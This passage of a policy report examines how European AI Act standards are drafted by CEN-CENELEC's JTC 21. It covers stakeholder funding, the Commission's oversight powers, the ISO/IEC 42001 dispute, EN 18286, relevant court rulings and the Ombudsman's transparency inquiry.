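The four EU-funded stakeholder organisations are Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers and ECOS for the environment. SBS provides the convenor, or chair, of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work.

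Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the convenors of SC 42's groups have significant power because they decide when there is consensus. By the same reasoning, SBS has significant power over some of the AI Act's most important standards. SBS represents businesses, and some of its members will have to comply with the standards they help to write.

EU funding for these organisations covers all their work on standards, including toys and machinery as well as AI. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects, for a total of about €4.2 million. ANEC has also used money from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries. It is preparing them to join their national mirror committees, which addresses a gap because the stakeholder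 organisations themselves have no vote. Some governments offer little help with joining. In the European Commission's *WORKSTREAM 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no contact person for small firms, civil society or academics who wanted to take part in standardisation.

Time is often a bigger obstacle than access. One expert who concentrated on a single working group told Gornet it took 300 hours a year, and another spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings. A large company can make standards work part of someone's job. Academics often do it on top of their normal work and get little credit, because standards do not name the people who wrote them. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

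Kilian and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 23 AI companies for *Making digital regulation work*, and many of these companies also found the standards process hard to join. The companies with the most influence are therefore the few that can pay people to attend meetings for years. A start-up selling hiring software may have no more say than a trade union.

Even so, large companies do not always win. According to one of Gornet's interviewees, industry at first opposed JTC 21's "trustworthiness framework", a standard intended to connect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission backed the project, and it went ahead. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. This claim, like the complaints about companies, is difficult to check while the drafts remain confidential.

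## Can public authorities stop a weak standard?

Outsiders cannot read JTC 21's working drafts, but European Commission officials can, and the Commission decides which finished standards to cite. In February 2026 the Commission described its powers over the AI standards to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It can set the task, follow the drafting and refuse the result, but it cannot write the text unless it gives up on the standard and adopts its own rules.

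### The request and the observers

The Commission's influence begins with the request, in which it tells CEN and CENELEC what the standards are for. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Commission had asked for standards that help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on their progress and how they have helped small firms and civil society groups take part. The Commission can use a request to raise the issue of bias, but the committee still decides what to do about it.

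Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They have no vote, but the drafters have good reason to listen to them because the same office will assess the finished standard. According to the Commission, the observers catch faults early that would otherwise lead to a rejection, as often happened when it relied on outside consultants. Their involvement may also make a rejection harder, because the officials would have to turn down a text they had advised on for years.

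The Commission says that once a draft meets the law, it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". This limit matters most where the Act is vague. Suppose one draft for hiring software allows a gap of two percentage points between men's and women's shortlisting rates, and another allows four. If both gaps could count as "acceptable" under Article 9, the Commission cannot insist on the stricter one. The European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights, and officials have the least power to overrule choices of this kind.

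### The assessment before citation

In February 2025 the Commission tried out its assessment on all the drafts. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, compared them with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can prove compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

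The officials found problems with the structure and scope of each standard, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission did not name the drafts at fault or say whether their requirements were too vague or too detailed. The review is good evidence that officials read the drafts critically, but not that they pushed for stricter ones.

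The checklist would stop some weak standards if it were applied strictly. For example, a clause telling developers of hiring software to reduce bias "where appropriate" would fail because it leaves plenty of room for arbitrary choices. But the checklist also advises drafters against interpreting legal requirements, and somebody has to interpret "acceptable". A committee that followed this advice literally would leave each company to decide what is acceptable, as a process standard does.

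### Formal objections and common specifications

Once a standard has been cited, a national government or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully meet the Act's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In 2015, after Germany objected, it restricted the citation of EN 474-1, a safety standard for earth-moving machinery. The clause on the operator's field of view gives no presumption of conformity for hydraulic excavators, although the rest of the standard keeps its effect.

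A government could use the same procedure against one clause of an AI standard, for example a clause that let companies accept almost any remaining bias. Its case would be harder to make, because inspectors can measure what an excavator driver sees but have no agreed measure of acceptable bias. By the time a government objects to a cited standard, companies may already have sold systems that follow it. The government would also be asking the Commission to reverse its own assessment.

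The Commission can also write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and they are the only check that lets the Commission choose the content. But Article 41 applies only where no cited standard covers the requirement and the Commission does not expect to cite one soon. To tighten a standard it has already cited, the Commission would first have to withdraw the citation.

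CEN and CENELEC missed both of their deadlines, yet the European Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would help companies interpret the Act but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI, has been the main test of the Commission's willingness to refuse a text. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system, and some participants wanted JTC 21 to use the international standard for this. An anonymous expert who worked on both JTC 21 and SC 42, its ISO and IEC counterpart, told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech". A Microsoft employee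 had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. If the company whose hiring software shortlists fewer women than men looks only at risk to itself, it will consider lawsuits, bad publicity and lost sales, and it may decide that a thorough fix costs more than it is worth. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to applicants. The anonymous expert said that the ISO and IEC definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

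Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, also said that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act because the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The participants eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what suited the Act and depart from the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The European Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

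So large companies do not always get the text they want. But the international standard was fairly easy to reject because it predated the Act and visibly conflicted with it on a basic definition. A European draft that used the right definition but required very little of companies would be harder to reject. Even this successful refusal caused a delay of more than a year.

CEN and CENELEC published the European standard EN 18286 in July 2026. It sets out requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records.

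It is still unclear how demanding the standard is. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and credits experts from ANEC, the EU-funded consumer organisation, with pressing for clear requirements. CEN-CENELEC produced the standard, however, and an independent assessment would have to compare what EN 18286 requires of a provider with what ISO/IEC 42001 would have required. Even a strict quality management standard mainly governs how a company organises its work. It cannot settle whether a three-point gap between men and women is acceptable, which is a matter for the unfinished risk management standard.

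### What the Court of Justice decided

*James Elliott Construction*, a case decided in October 2016, began with defective crushed stone under a building in Ireland. The contractor sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard with legal effects is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also cited the Commission's control over the system, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations.

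This ruling made it difficult for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". The European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law. A year later the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts, but it still treated the technical content as a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

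In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused because the standards organisations sell these documents and claim copyright in them. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards, because people must have free access to the law. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it.

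Neither ruling gives the public a right to minutes or participants' names. The European Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect and so are not part of EU law. It also says it must withhold them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The second point goes further than the Court did. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the judges took no position on whether an overriding public interest might also cover documents from the drafting process.

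EU law gives access to documents that an institution holds, and the Commission says it does not hold the minutes, although several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's documents. The list of experts on that platform omits their employers, so winning a legal case for access might still not reveal whom they work for. Someone who has only the finished standard can see that it contains no limit on bias, but not whether an earlier draft had one or who got it removed.

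### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the risk management standard. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. The complaint also called for publication of working documents, disclosure of consultants' clients and a better balance of interests on the committee. In late August, the Commission answered that it did not have the requested information.

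The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including the results of any reviews of the draft standards. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission clarified how it monitors the standards work, but Anjinho wrote in April that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards organisations more open.

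On 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. Her office's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, it meaningfully reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and suggested how to do so.

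The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether the standards are strong enough. Only one AI standard had been cited, so there was little experience yet of how the Commission's review works when a finished text is weak and companies are waiting for it.

### Disclosure rules and a second track

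Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules on membership, conflicts of interest and transparency similar to those for the European Commission's expert groups, which advise the Commission on laws and policy. The Commission replied that members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it needs.

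That is a good objection to the rule on conflicts of interest, but not to disclosure. A committee can require its members to name their employer, and consultants to name the client who pays them, without excluding anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that it would need to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that private organisations decide their own procedures. A list of employers would hardly reduce sales of the finished standards, though publishing drafts might. The Commission had earlier cited data protection as a reason not to share minutes and names. CEN and CENELEC could address much of that concern by asking experts for consent when they join, or by publishing the number of experts from each employer without their names.

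The Commission could build on the participation reports it already requires by adding a disclosure duty to its next request. CEN and CENELEC could refuse that request. Disclosure would help resolve the disputed membership figures and expose cases in which experts from several countries share an employer, but it would not give trade unions or start-ups the staff to attend more meetings.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the firm Beyond Reach Consulting, propose dividing responsibility for drafting between the European standards bodies and the Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would still write standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission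 would preside over common specifications for products that affect many groups in different settings, including where people's interests conflict directly with the provider's or where the need to protect them is politically contested. Yeung regards the standards for high-risk AI as a good example of the Commission's category.

Under this proposal, CEN and CENELEC could still set the format for log files, while the Commission would decide how much bias hiring software may have. Value judgements would rest with an institution that answers to the European Parliament. But a single AI standard can involve both technical questions and value judgements, and Yeung and Shaw say that somebody still has to work out the procedures and the criteria for choosing a route. Article 41 also treats common specifications as a fallback, so making them the normal route would probably require a change in the law.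 The Commission says it values the consensus between industry and society that standardisation produces.

Companies could still influence the text if the Commission were in charge. Its AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a process that Corporate Europe Observatory considered at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, who included academics. Other groups did not attend these workshops, although almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in the code. Common specifications drafted in the same way could give companies similar privileges, so Yeung and Shaw's second track would need rules on who may meet the drafters and whether the drafters must answer everyone's comments.
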